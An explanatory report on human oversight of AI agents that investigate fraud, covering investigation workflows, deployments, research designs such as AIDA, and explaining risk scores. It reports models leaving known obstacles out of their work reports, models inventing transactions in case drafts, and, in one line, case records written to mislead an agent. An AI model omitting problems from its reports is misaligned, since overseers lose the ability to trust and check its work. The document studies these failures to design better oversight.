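# Human oversight of AI agents that investigate fraud

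## Fraud investigation work and what an AI agent takes over

Fraud investigators establish whether a payment, insurance claim, tax return or account involves deliberate deception, and assemble the evidence for whoever must act on the finding. They work for banks, insurers, tax authorities, benefit agencies and the internal audit departments of large companies. Much of their job is retrieving records from separate computer systems and reading them, and some organisations have begun to give that part to an investigation agent. This is a language-model system (the technology behind chatbots) that uses software tools to retrieve the evidence on a case and then writes up what it found, often with a proposed verdict such as fraud, not fraud or escalate. Human oversight means that a person can examine the agent's work, reject it and answer for the outcome. Whether anyone can do this in practice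 depends heavily on which parts of the investigation people have stopped doing themselves.

### Detection and investigation

Detection software checks every record, often millions of them, and flags a transaction, claim, return or account as possibly fraudulent if it breaks a rule or a statistical model scores it above a threshold. These alerts go into a queue, and an investigation usually starts with one of them. The investigator has to establish what happened, who took part and whether there is an innocent explanation.

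Unusual payments often have innocent explanations. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, mentions an inheritance, a gift and the sale of a property, any of which can bring in a sum far out of line with the account's history. Monitoring software is working as intended when it flags such a payment, but finding out that the payment is harmless requires looking at the customer's circumstances.

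A false positive is an honest case that the software or the investigator treats as fraud, and a false negative is a fraud that they miss. Lowering the alert threshold reduces false negatives but produces more false positives. At the alert stage, a false positive mostly takes up staff time. Baran Ozkan, chief executive of the compliance-software company Flagright, put the cost at $10 to $30 for each one in PYMNTS's *AI Moves Compliance From Detection to Investigation* (2026). If the investigation doesn't correct the mistake, the customer may lose an account, be refused a refund, or be reported to the authorities. US law forbids the bank to tell the customer about such a report. False negatives are harder to count, because nobody opens a case on a transaction that raised no alert. FFIEC acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every illicit payment.

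### From alert to referral

In *Know Your Enemy*, a talk to auditors in May 2026, Santosh Vasudevan used synthetic data to show how a case runs. In his example, a company pays invoices under $10,000 without human approval. One supplier submits four in six days, for $9,800, $9,750, $9,900 and $9,850, and the payment system approves them all, for a total of $39,300. A simple rule detects the pattern and raises an alert.

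The investigator now gathers the supplier's payment history and registration details, the company's purchasing policy, and records of earlier cases of the same kind. In a bank, according to FFIEC, investigators use account systems, the bank's information on who the customer is, and outside sources such as web searches and subscription databases. The investigator then reads the records and looks for links between people and accounts. In another of Vasudevan's examples, two suppliers registered two days apart, in neighbouring units of one building, with tax numbers 14 apart, and the same employee approved both.

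From here the work resembles hypothesis testing, which examiners call the fraud theory approach. Fraud Magazine (2019) described the usual steps as analysing the available data, then creating, testing and refining a hypothesis. For the four invoices, the hypothesis would be that the supplier split one large purchase to stay under the limit, and the alternative would be that it did four small jobs in a busy week. The examiner could find out which is right by checking purchase orders or calling the department that ordered the work. The examiner has to be ready for either result, because the aim, according to the Journal of Accountancy, is to gather enough proof to "support or refute" an allegation. The journal also notes that examiners assume from the outset that every case will end in litigation.

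Investigators often do not make the final decision. According to the FFIEC, bank investigators typically forward their written conclusions, with any recommendation, to a person or committee that decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, the form US financial institutions use to notify the Treasury. The FFIEC calls this decision an "inherently subjective judgment". The bank does not have to prove that a crime took place, since law enforcement investigates afterwards. But when a company drops a supplier or an insurer refuses a claim, there may be no second investigation.

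FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, divides the path from monitoring to filing into six stages in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). It notes that cases sometimes go back a stage, for example when a reviewer wants more information. Institutions filed about 2.75 million reports in 2019, of which 2.3 million concerned newly reported activity. In a 2018 survey, 13 banks had indicated that 42% of cases lead to a report. FinCEN used that rate to estimate that staff had reviewed about 5.6 million cases to produce the 2.3 million reports. By that estimate, more than half of the cases that passed an initial review of the alert did not lead to a report.

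Most of the steps mix clerical work with judgement, in different proportions.

| Step | Clerical part | Part that calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Running rules and scores over all records | Setting the threshold; dismissing alerts with an evident innocent cause |
| Gathering records | Retrieving histories, registrations, policies and past cases | Knowing which further record to ask for |
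| Reading | Extracting names, dates and amounts | Noticing what is odd, what is missing and what speaks for the customer |
| Linking people and accounts | Matching addresses, tax numbers and approvers | Telling collusion from coincidence |
| Forming and testing a theory | Comparing the theory with each record | Thinking of the innocent explanation and looking for evidence of it |
| Decision | Logging the outcome | Weighing the evidence |
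| Report or referral | Completing the form, attaching documents | Stating the grounds for suspicion fairly |

Vasudevan divides the work between agent and auditor more sharply. In the talk, a demonstration agent named Balto retrieves the transaction history of ten suppliers (30 to 45 minutes by hand), finds the relevant section of the policy (10 to 20 minutes), matches the case with earlier ones and puts the findings into a standard memo. The auditor still supplies the business context, decides borderline cases and signs off. "The legwork is automatable. The judgment isn't," one slide reads. This division is convincing for retrieval and formatting, but less so for reading. Condensing a long exchange of letters into a paragraph requires judgment about what to leave out, and the person who decides the case may never learn that such a choice was made.

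### Where the person stands

Organisations can place the human in three positions. In the first, a person approves each decision before it affects the customer, and so can catch a mistaken verdict before it does harm. In the second, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop or reverse its actions, but the person has to notice a mistake in time. People in the field call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", though conference speakers do not always use the terms this way. In the third, the system closes cases unattended and a person audits some of them afterwards, so the person can find a mistake only after the customer has lived with the consequences. A single organisation may well use all three, for instance by letting software close the most trivial alerts while a committee signs every report to the authorities.

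The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is piloting an agent that would leave each decision to an employee. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reported in November on remarks that Jim Clifford, the agency's director of return integrity and compliance services, made at a conference and in a later interview. The IRS already uses machine-learning models to pick out anomalies in tax returns, and compares the returns with other data to find those with a high risk of identity theft or fraud. Clifford considers the agency "pretty good" at this detection. He wants the agent to help with the later work, in which employees sort correspondence and read what taxpayers send in. It would review and summarise the taxpayer's response, "build a case" and hand it to an employee "at the point where it's really ready to make a decision". Clifford said a human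 will always make the judgements. He had no date for deployment, and the article gives no estimate of the time the tool would save.

Clifford described the work as "clerical, rote". Sorting letters surely is, but building a case, in the investigator's sense, is different because a case already contains a theory of what happened. Suppose a taxpayer explains on the ninth page of a reply that a former spouse filed the disputed return. An employee who reads the agent's summary instead of the whole reply will miss this explanation unless the agent included it or something prompts the employee to check the original.

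The IRS, which runs the pilot, has some trouble keeping track of its AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses of AI in the IRS inventory as of June 2025, 61% of them still in development. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that the inventory omitted several AI tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. One research group had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

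Revolut, a London-founded financial company with more than 70 million customers, already runs agents at scale. The most quoted figures come from Lindsey Irvine, chief marketing officer of Nebius, which supplies Revolut with computing power. She gave them in a conference session that Nebius presented. *Nebius CMO says Revolut's AI agents now handle 2 million anti-money-laundering tasks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports her saying that the agents process more than 2 million tasks a month, that an investigation which used to take six human touch points now has "one human in the loop", and that the agents have raised the precision of Revolut's fraud predictions (the share of flagged cases that turn out to be fraud) by more than 21%.

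A longer account by the same supplier, Nebius' *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, clarifies these numbers. The 2 million tasks concern roughly 700,000 customers, or about three each, which suggests that a task is usually one step, such as a check against a sanctions list, rather than a whole investigation. Nebius writes that money-laundering investigations that required up to six human touchpoints now need close to one, so the "one human" figure counts how many times a person handles each case, not how many employees oversee the work. Nebius also credits a 21% gain in precision to PRAGMA, a model that Revolut trained on customers' transactions, which would make it an improvement in detection and not in how well the agents investigate.

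Which position the human occupies is less clear. Nebius writes that a human is ultimately accountable for every decision that affects a customer, which sounds like approval, but also that the agents "monitor and act against risky activity", that a leader can step in and review a case, and that staff can replay any stage for an audit. Nikolay Donets, who leads machine learning engineering at Revolut, was firmer at a 2026 conference. Air Street Press' *How Revolut runs AI at scale* gives the rule that no AI system makes a decision that can change someone's life. When a listener asked how soon that might change, Donets replied, "This year, definitely no." The rule may or may not cover a temporary block on an account. Revolut's US chief executive, Cetin Duransoy, has claimed in American Banker's *AI beats humans at transaction monitoring, Revolut US CEO says* that AI does "statistically significantly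 better than human reviews" at monitoring transactions. Managers who believe this will find it harder to justify paying for human reviews.

Lichtenberg also reports that a Milan court put Revolut's Italian operations under a year of judicial administration in November 2026, citing "serious deficiencies" in its controls against money laundering. The order is not a criminal charge, and Revolut said it takes its obligations extremely seriously. Lichtenberg does not connect the deficiencies with the agents, and the order is not evidence about the agents either way.

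### How much time an agent saves

Nearly every published figure comes from a company that sells the tools or advises on them, or from a customer speaking alongside its supplier. First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) is the best documented example. In Crosman's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026), the bank says that agents halve the time its staff need to research alerts. Its supplier Nasdaq Verafin gives the same 50% in *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, for sanctions alerts and for the closer background checks that banks run on riskier customers. For fraud cases, *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO's Fraud Case Investigation*, from another supplier, Pindrop, reports that investigations run 35 to 40% faster. It puts the saving at 11 to 13 minutes on an average case, which implies that a case used to take about half an hour.

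Pindrop also reports that the team completed 42% more cases without extra staff. If each case took 35 to 40% less time, the same people could have completed 54 to 67% more. The figures may cover different periods or tasks. If they don't, some of the time saved on each case was not used to complete more cases.

Other claims about savings vary widely. The consultancy EY reports 50% less time per money-laundering investigation. The highest figure, from SymphonyAI's *90% reduction in manual effort* (2026), concerns sanctions screening at an unnamed US institution, where software matched names so broadly that staff faced a very large number of false hits. Such repetitive work leaves much to save, so the figure should not be applied to fraud cases in which the facts are disputed. The lowest figure, from McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, is a gain of 15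 to 20% where AI supports human investigators. McKinsey, which advises banks on these projects, considers that supporting role one reason the savings have stayed small. The commercial argument therefore favours reducing people's direct involvement in cases.

Measuring how much time agents save requires a reliable estimate of how long the work takes without them, and that estimate is disputed. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) gives 21.41 hours of work for every suspicious activity report, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. The higher number is based on answers from 15 banks, and the institute represents banks that would like the burden to shrink. But FinCEN's 2020 estimate left out the research that goes into assembling a case, which is the work agents do, because it lacked data. It allowed 20 minutes to decide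 whether a case merits a new report and 25 minutes to document a decision not to file. Trade bodies objected to the later 1.98-hour figure on similar grounds, arguing in SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* that the process includes investigating, obtaining documents and a second review. Published research does not yet establish how long the work takes with agents, either. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation that Gabani (2026) examined in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* cleanly reports even how long a system takes per decision. Agents very plausibly save time on gathering information, but no one has measured how much they save over a whole case, including the time to check their work.

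### What does not get faster

In Vasudevan's timings, an AI agent cuts the time needed to gather evidence on an alert from 30 to 60 minutes to 30 to 60 seconds, while human review still takes minutes. Case files can therefore reach reviewers faster than they can read them, and the easiest way to keep up is to read less of each file. The agent's speed does not by itself make checking faster, because to find out whether a statement in the file is true, the reviewer still has to open and read the record behind it, as the investigator did before.

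The reviewer also starts out knowing less than someone who spent an hour collecting the records, who would know things the write-up leaves out, such as which search came back empty, which document the customer was slow to send, and which explanation looked good until the dates failed to match. A reviewer who receives a finished file gets the agent's selection of records and very often its proposed verdict, which people tend to accept (automation bias). Bank committees have long decided cases from files that others prepared, but they could ask an investigator who had read the records what else was in them.

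David Dawson, who runs anti-money-laundering compliance at FNBO, told Nasdaq Verafin that manual gathering gives investigators "variable starting points". An agent that queries the same systems every time should make these more consistent. But if nobody has connected the agent to a particular database, every case file will lack its records, and investigators who no longer gather records themselves will have little chance to notice.

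## How the agent assembles a case file

An investigation agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that work in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a database query. The software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request or, once it has enough information, a summary and a verdict. A record can be missing from the finished file because the agent never asked for it, the search failed, or the summary left it out, and the person reading the file cannot tell which.

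Gabani found that published evidence on agents that investigate fraud comes mainly from three systems, too few to support general conclusions. One gathers intelligence on scams, and the other two produce something close to a case file. *FAA Framework* (Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that investigates card payments. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that drafts the narrative of a suspicious activity report, the part in which a bank explains who did what, when and how.

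A newer design, AIDA, comes from cybersecurity. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that decide whether an alert on a company's network points to an attack. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles such alerts.) The task is structured much like investigating a fraud alert. Unlike the two fraud papers, the study measured how agents react when a search finds nothing.

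### Choosing and running the searches

The FAA Framework starts from a transaction number. Its agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, usually first checks that the transaction exists in the database. It then works in steps, each with three phases. In the first phase, it picks a lead to check, such as whether the place of purchase fits where the cardholder lives. In the second, it writes Python code to query the database, compute statistics or draw a chart, and a second model describes any chart. If the code fails, the agent can rewrite it until it runs. In the third, the agent interprets the result alongside its earlier findings and decides whether to continue. Investigations took about seven steps on average, and roughly a fifth of the steps contributed nothing to the decision.

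The agent's searches clearly help it recognise fraud. To check that GPT-4o had not memorised the data, Shuster and colleagues asked it to classify 50 transactions without an investigation. It got 29 right and recognised only 6 of the 25 frauds. In the main test of 500 transactions, the full system recognised more than 98% of the frauds.

That test was easier than real casework. Both datasets were synthetic, and in one of them most merchant names contained the word "fraud". The model called every transaction fraudulent until the researchers deleted that word. Half of the test transactions were frauds, a far higher share than in the full datasets. The published scores imply that the system called between 1 and 2.5% of honest payments fraudulent. If only one alert in ten were a real fraud, then at the same error rates 10 to 18% of the payments it called fraudulent would be honest.

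Co-Investigator AI chooses its searches based on the type of crime suspected. Software extracts warning signs from the records, and statistical models rank the crimes that the signs suggest, such as a romance scam or the exploitation of an elderly customer. A planning agent then starts the specialist agents relevant to those crimes. The seven specialists include one for payments linked to high-risk countries, one for the wording of customers' messages and one for disputed charges. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists. A privacy filter masks sensitive details before the data goes to an outside language model, then restores them in the draft so that investigators can check real names.

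The FAA agent can follow any lead, but it may miss the right one. Co-Investigator AI should be more consistent from case to case, but if it guesses the wrong crime at the start, it brings in the wrong specialists unless an investigator or a later finding corrects the guess.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an agent looks for purchase orders behind the four invoices in Vasudevan's example, each just under the $10,000 approval limit, and finds none. The supplier may have invented the work. But the orders may exist under a slightly different company name or in a system the agent isn't connected to, or the purchasing database may have been offline during the search.

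Tsegai and colleagues tested how agents handle such results. They replayed four days of recorded network activity through a monitoring system and took 1,247 of the alerts it raised, including 225 that came from an attack. They gave these to agents built in five common ways, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent could search the surrounding records and had to dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. Even the best of the five dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

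Many of these mistakes followed empty searches. ReAct, one of the five designs, lets each result guide the next request. It dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records, and 98.6% when every search came back empty. This does not prove that the empty results caused the dismissals, because some attacks may leave fewer records and so be harder to recognise. But none of the five designs checked whether the agent had searched enough before it closed an alert. In fraud work, an incomplete search could count against a supplier if it missed a purchase order, or in the supplier's favour if it missed a customer complaint.

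In AIDA, the language model passes each search request to the Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model. The Executor checks the request, runs it, retries if there is a temporary fault, and writes the outcome to a ledger that never overwrites old entries. Each entry shows whether the search found records, found none, or failed. The model may still draw the wrong conclusion from an empty search, but it cannot make a failed search appear as an empty one in the ledger, where an analyst can look up the outcome.

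AIDA also sets a stricter standard for closing an alert than for escalating one. The agent needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert, but to dismiss one it needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a search complete enough to justify closing it. So it made an average of 4.8 tool calls before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, while the five common designs made roughly the same number in both cases.

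### Testing the theory

An agent that has settled on an explanation should look for reasons it might be wrong, as a fraud examiner would. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, however, asking agents to review their own conclusions introduced more mistakes than it corrected. One design changed 95 decisions on review, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. Another, which wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 and introduced 132. The first design made most of its changes without reading any new records, so it was mainly reinterpreting what it had already read.

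AIDA divides the work among components that receive different information. The Strategist plans the searches and proposes a verdict, citing the ledger entries that support it. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks whether the ledger supports each factual claim, then either points to evidence that contradicts the verdict or names missing information that could change it. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides the case or sends it back for another round of searching, up to a limit of three rounds.

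In one alert that turned out to be harmless, the Strategist found seven successful logins to one email account from one address within three minutes. It concluded that a script was at work and proposed treating the alert as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary replied that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge dismissed the alert. The Adversary could separate the recorded logins from the inference about a script because the Strategist had to state its claim and cite its evidence first.

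AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) among the 1,247 alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, more than any of the five common designs but close to the actual share of attacks. The Judge correctly overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all for harmless alerts that the Strategist had proposed escalating.

It is less clear which parts of the design are responsible for its performance. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, removing the Judge raised the number of false alarms from one to nine. Removing the Adversary made no statistically significant difference, although including it more than doubled the amount of text the system used. Every case in the main test ended in the first round, so no complaint about missing evidence led to another search. Other models used the extra rounds, with mixed results. One corrected seven mistakes and introduced none, while a much weaker model corrected 18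 and introduced 33.

The attacks were also rather uniform. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of automated scanning, which leave many similar traces. A fraud case more often depends on a single document, and the person under investigation can reply. Escalating a harmless network alert wastes an analyst's time, but a wrong fraud verdict can make someone lose an account or a refund if a reviewer accepts it. A fraud agent should therefore have to complete its search for innocent explanations before it proposes a verdict of fraud, not just before it closes a case.

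### From findings to a written file

The agent must then turn its findings into text that a person can read in minutes. Naik and colleagues first tried giving raw case data directly to general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent for simple cases, but when a case had several suspects and long transaction histories, the models invented interactions and transactions, even when instructed not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. Current models are much stronger, but a reviewer still cannot tell from fluent prose whether a transaction took place.

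In Co-Investigator AI, one agent writes the narrative from the findings of specialist agents. Another compares the amounts, dates and identities in the draft with the original data, and flags any of the specialists' findings that the draft omits. The investigator then edits the draft. Naik and colleagues avoided an "approve-and-go" design, in which the investigator would only have to accept the text.

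The system's published results are weaker than they look. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated its drafts on a scale from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues convert these to 70% and 61%, and in their conclusion they present the second figure as a time saving of roughly 61%. But a rating of 3.06 is almost exactly the middle of the scale. It indicates that the investigators found the drafts moderately helpful, and it does not measure time saved. Naik and colleagues also do not report the number of drafts, and they had no comparison group of investigators working without the system.

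The FAA Framework writes its report in two stages. A report-writing agent first describes every step and the evidence it produced, then extracts the evidence it identifies as most important. The analyst receives this shorter version with a verdict. Shuster and colleagues used a language model to evaluate the quality of the evidence in the longer version. The model rated all the evidence as relevant and 65 to 76% of it as adding something new. The verdicts rely on the shorter version, and their accuracy suggests that it usually kept enough evidence to classify the synthetic cases. But nobody measured what the filtering removed, or whether an analyst would have wanted to see it.

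### What makes a file checkable

A reviewer needs to be able to check a case file without repeating the whole investigation. A file might include the sentence "The supplier submitted invoices for $9,800, $9,750, $9,900 and $9,850 within six days." Each amount should link to the right page of the original invoice, because even a careful store of evidence may hold only extracts. AIDA's ledger, for example, keeps only the fields of a search result that the investigation needs.

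Source links can be wrong. Software can detect a link to an invoice that does not exist. If the invoice exists but shows a different amount or belongs to another supplier, someone has to compare it with the sentence that cites it. AIDA assigns a first check of this kind to the Adversary, but the Adversary is also a language model, so a person should still open the records that matter most to the verdict.

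The agent might then write, "The supplier split one purchase to avoid the approval limit." This is an inference, and no invoice can confirm it. For the file to be checkable, the agent has to label the sentence as an inference, list the observations behind it, and give the alternative explanation, which here is four small jobs in a busy week. If the agent puts the inference in the same paragraph as the invoice amounts and cites the same four links for both, the accusation looks as well documented as the amounts. Separating them also makes it easier for a reviewer to accept every observation and still reject the inference. Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict is the separate problem of faithfulness.

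The file should also list the searches that found nothing, those that failed and those that the agent never ran. A ledger like AIDA's supplies the first two. The third is harder because the ledger has no entry for a search that nobody requested. In a second test scenario, with 337 alerts, AIDA missed one attack for this reason. The Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once during the attack, so the search returned only the original alert. All three reasoning components then agreed on a verdict from this incomplete evidence. Investigators could reduce the risk by writing a checklist of expected searches for each type of alert. The software would then report any item missing from the ledger, such as a search of the purchase orders.

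The agent needs to look for evidence of innocence as deliberately as it looks for evidence of fraud. All seven of Co-Investigator AI's specialists look for warning signs, and none is assigned to look for a harmless explanation. This suits a document meant to explain a suspicion, but it limits what the checking agent can catch. The checking agent can spot a missing warning sign by comparing the draft with the specialists' findings, but it may have no finding to compare if the draft omits the property sale that explains a large deposit. A better design would start from the ordinary explanations for each type of alert, such as the inheritances, gifts and property sales that bank examiners mention, and require the agent to look for records of each. The agent would then report in the file what it found, including the explanations it could not rule out.

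### What the summary leaves out

The main danger when an agent condenses a case is that it will leave something out. A reviewer can check a false statement, but could follow every source link in the file, find every sentence correct, and still never learn about an omitted document that would have changed the decision.

Kerry Thornhill gives a hypothetical example in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a response to the US tax agency's pilot. The agency holds a woman's tax return for an identity check. She writes back that she has lived at a new address since March, and attaches her lease, a utility bill and an employer's letter as proof. The agent's summary amounts to "address documents provided". An employee with a queue of cases reads the summary and keeps the hold, and the woman receives a notice that her response did not resolve the concern.

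The summary is accurate, but it omits nearly everything that made the reply persuasive. The employee cannot tell that there were three documents, who issued them, or whether they agree on the address and the date of the move. The employer's letter may matter most, since it could connect the woman to both the address and the income on the return. She cannot correct the omission because she cannot know that the letter never reached the person who decided. Contestability points out that the public account of the pilot does not make clear whether employees will receive the original pages or only the summary.

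A summary can also hide the fact that the agent never read a document. If the employer's letter were a scan that the software could not open, "address documents provided" would still be true. Models do leave out such problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the company's two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. The tests did not concern fraud investigations. The models' system card, a safety document, refers to "known obstacles", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the models had met the problem and left it out of their report. OpenAI found that added instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. The models are far more capable than those used in the three published designs, which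 suggests that greater capability alone will not make agents report what went wrong.

Instructing the model to report obstacles helps, but an organisation can also have ordinary software report them. The program that opens the attachments can record that three arrived and one failed to open, and print this at the top of the case file regardless of what the model writes. The employee would then know to open the employer's letter. Neither this log nor the list of searches should depend on the model's account of its work, because case records can contain text that the suspect wrote to mislead the agent.

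The file needs a separate line for each document, giving its issuer, its date and what it supports, with a link to the page. A log of opened files would not help if the agent read the letter but left out what it said. In the woman's case, this would add three lines. For a company that sends 400 pages of contracts, the list could be nearly as tiring to read as the contracts, and someone would still have to decide which pages to read in full.

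## Explaining a risk score and explaining a verdict

An investigator who asks why a payment was flagged may want to know why the model gave it a high score, or what evidence there is for and against the customer having committed fraud. People call both answers explanations, and it is easy to confuse them. For example, a model may have scored a transfer at 0.70 mainly because of its size. That explanation of the score can be accurate even if the customer was buying a car and committed no fraud.

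### How much each input adds to a score

Feature attribution breaks a model's score into the amount that each input contributed. The usual method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the score is the payoff. The contribution of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

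*N* is the full set of *n* inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The square bracket is the rise in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore gives the average rise from adding *i*, across all orderings.

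Suppose a model scores a payment on two things, whether the amount is large and whether the payee is new. The score is 0.10 if neither is true, 0.30 for a large amount alone, 0.20 for a new payee alone and 0.70 for both. Adding the large amount first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a rise of 0.20. Adding it after the new payee raises the score from 0.20 to 0.70, a rise of 0.50. The amount's contribution is the average of these two rises, 0.35. The new payee raises the score by 0.10 if added first and by 0.40 if added second, so its contribution is 0.25. The two contributions add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

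The two contributions add up to the full rise of 0.60, but they don't show how much of it depends on the combination. A large amount alone adds 0.20 and a new payee alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.30, half of the rise, appears only when the two occur together, and the formula splits it equally between them. Someone who reads "amount 0.35, payee 0.25" would not guess that either one alone leaves the score low.

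Real models have many more inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of groups, so 20 inputs produce more than a million. TreeSHAP, an algorithm for models built from many decision trees, avoids having to evaluate every group. Such models are common in fraud detection, and *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes TreeSHAP as close to a default choice there. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so attribution software generally fills the gap with values from other records, and the choice of records affects the result.

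*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) shows how such figures reach an analyst. Its system looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. For each customer, it computes 280 contributions, keeps the ten largest, and has a language model turn them into a short narrative. The prompt restricts the language model to those ten, and people review the narratives periodically. This last step needs monitoring because a language model can write a fluent account that departs from the logic of the underlying model. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) raises this risk about such explanation layers.

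Even a perfect attribution describes only the model. The 0.25 for a new payee means that the model has learned to raise the score for new payees, not that new payees cause fraud. When two inputs tend to move together, such as the age of an account and the number of people it has paid, the way the attribution divides the score between them can be misleading. The figures would be identical for a thief and for the car buyer if both made the same payment. The formula also divides up a score in the same way whether the score is correct or mistaken.

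Attribution also works badly when records are suspicious because of how they relate to each other. In money laundering, a large transfer usually looks odd only because of its place in a chain, for instance when one account sends money to many others. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) found that different types of fraud often had overlapping attributions, and concluded that attribution is fundamentally unable to express such patterns. That conclusion is too strong, because attribution can identify an input as important if it measures the pattern, such as the number of accounts paid within an hour of a deposit, but someone has to think of the pattern beforehand and build that input.

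### Codes, changes and precedents

Many systems reduce an attribution to a reason code, a phrase such as "large payment to new payee" that software picks from a fixed list. Codes are quick to read and easy to count, but thousands of customers can receive the same one, so an investigator learns little from it about any particular customer.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. With an alert threshold of 0.50, the payment in the example would have raised no alert if the payee had been familiar (0.30) or the amount had been ordinary (0.20). Both statements are true, so whoever designs the screen has to choose which to show. They help an investigator mainly by identifying facts worth checking. For example, the customer may have paid this garage for years, and the garage may have changed banks. In that case the input "new payee" is wrong, and the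 correct value would have produced no alert.

Counterfactuals can also cover relationships. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for spotting fraud in business deposits made after hours, removes one counterparty at a time from the network of transactions and recalculates the probability of fraud. *ChequeMark* presents the difference as a causal explanation, but it explains only what caused the score. It shows that the model relied on the link to that counterparty, not whether the two parties did anything together. Because each counterfactual requires extra computation, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) proposes attributions for every transaction and counterfactuals only for blocked payments that a cardholder disputes or an analyst reviews, an estimated 2 to 5% of those blocked.

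A language model that made a judgement may not give a useful answer when asked what would have changed it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. The models made simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then tried to edit the details so that their own answer would flip. The researchers ran each edited version in a fresh session to see whether it did. On the income task, 97% of the edits worked, but they were usually far larger than necessary. When asked what would have made a house worth over $1.5 million, o3 gave the biggest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the share of income edits that flipped the answer fell to 36%.

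Those models are well behind the current ones, though Mayne and colleagues saw no clear sign that more capable models did better. The remedy doesn't depend on the model. Software can change the record, run the case again and report the result, so nobody has to rely on the model's own account.

Investigators also reason from precedent, and an agent can retrieve the most similar earlier cases with their outcomes, which can be useful when a supplier has tried the same trick before. But software determines which cases count as similar, and an earlier outcome records what someone decided, which may have been wrong. If investigators once treated a kind of honest customer as suspicious and nobody corrected them, the precedents will make the next such customer look more suspicious. It would help to list how the current case differs from each earlier one, as well as how it is similar.

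### A system that must cite its evidence

Codes, attributions and counterfactuals mostly explain scores. To explain a conclusion about a person, an agent has to connect it to records. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, describe a system that does this for money-laundering alerts and then tests whether the cited records matter to the decision. (AML stands for anti-money laundering, and triage is the quick first sorting of alerts.)

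The system first collects a small bundle of evidence. It filters records by customer, date, type of alert and access rights, then ranks those that remain by relevance. Each bundle contains a quota of items from the bank's policies and descriptions of known laundering methods, the customer's profile, the transactions and similar past cases. Every item has a fixed identifier. The system prioritizes the newest version of a policy and drops near-duplicates.

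A language model reads the bundle and fills in a structured record. It chooses to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert, gives a confidence level, writes a short rationale and recommends next steps. Every paragraph of the rationale must cite at least one item from the bundle. The model must also list supporting evidence separately from evidence that contradicts the decision or is missing, so the record has a place for evidence of an innocent explanation.

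A verifier then checks that every cited item exists and that amounts, dates and their order match the records. If a check fails, the verifier sends the model a description of the error, such as a total that conflicts with a particular transaction, and the model writes a corrected version.

In the last stage, the system runs counterfactual checks. It makes small, plausible changes to the reasons the model gave, such as lowering a counterparty's risk rating or deleting one suspicious path of transfers. It also removes cited evidence altogether. If the model's stated reason for escalating an alert was a particular transfer, removing that transfer should change its decision, or at least its rationale. The system keeps a counterfactual only if it also changes the result of a separate validator, which is either a set of rules or a small scoring model. The analyst receives the remaining counterfactuals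 with the decision.

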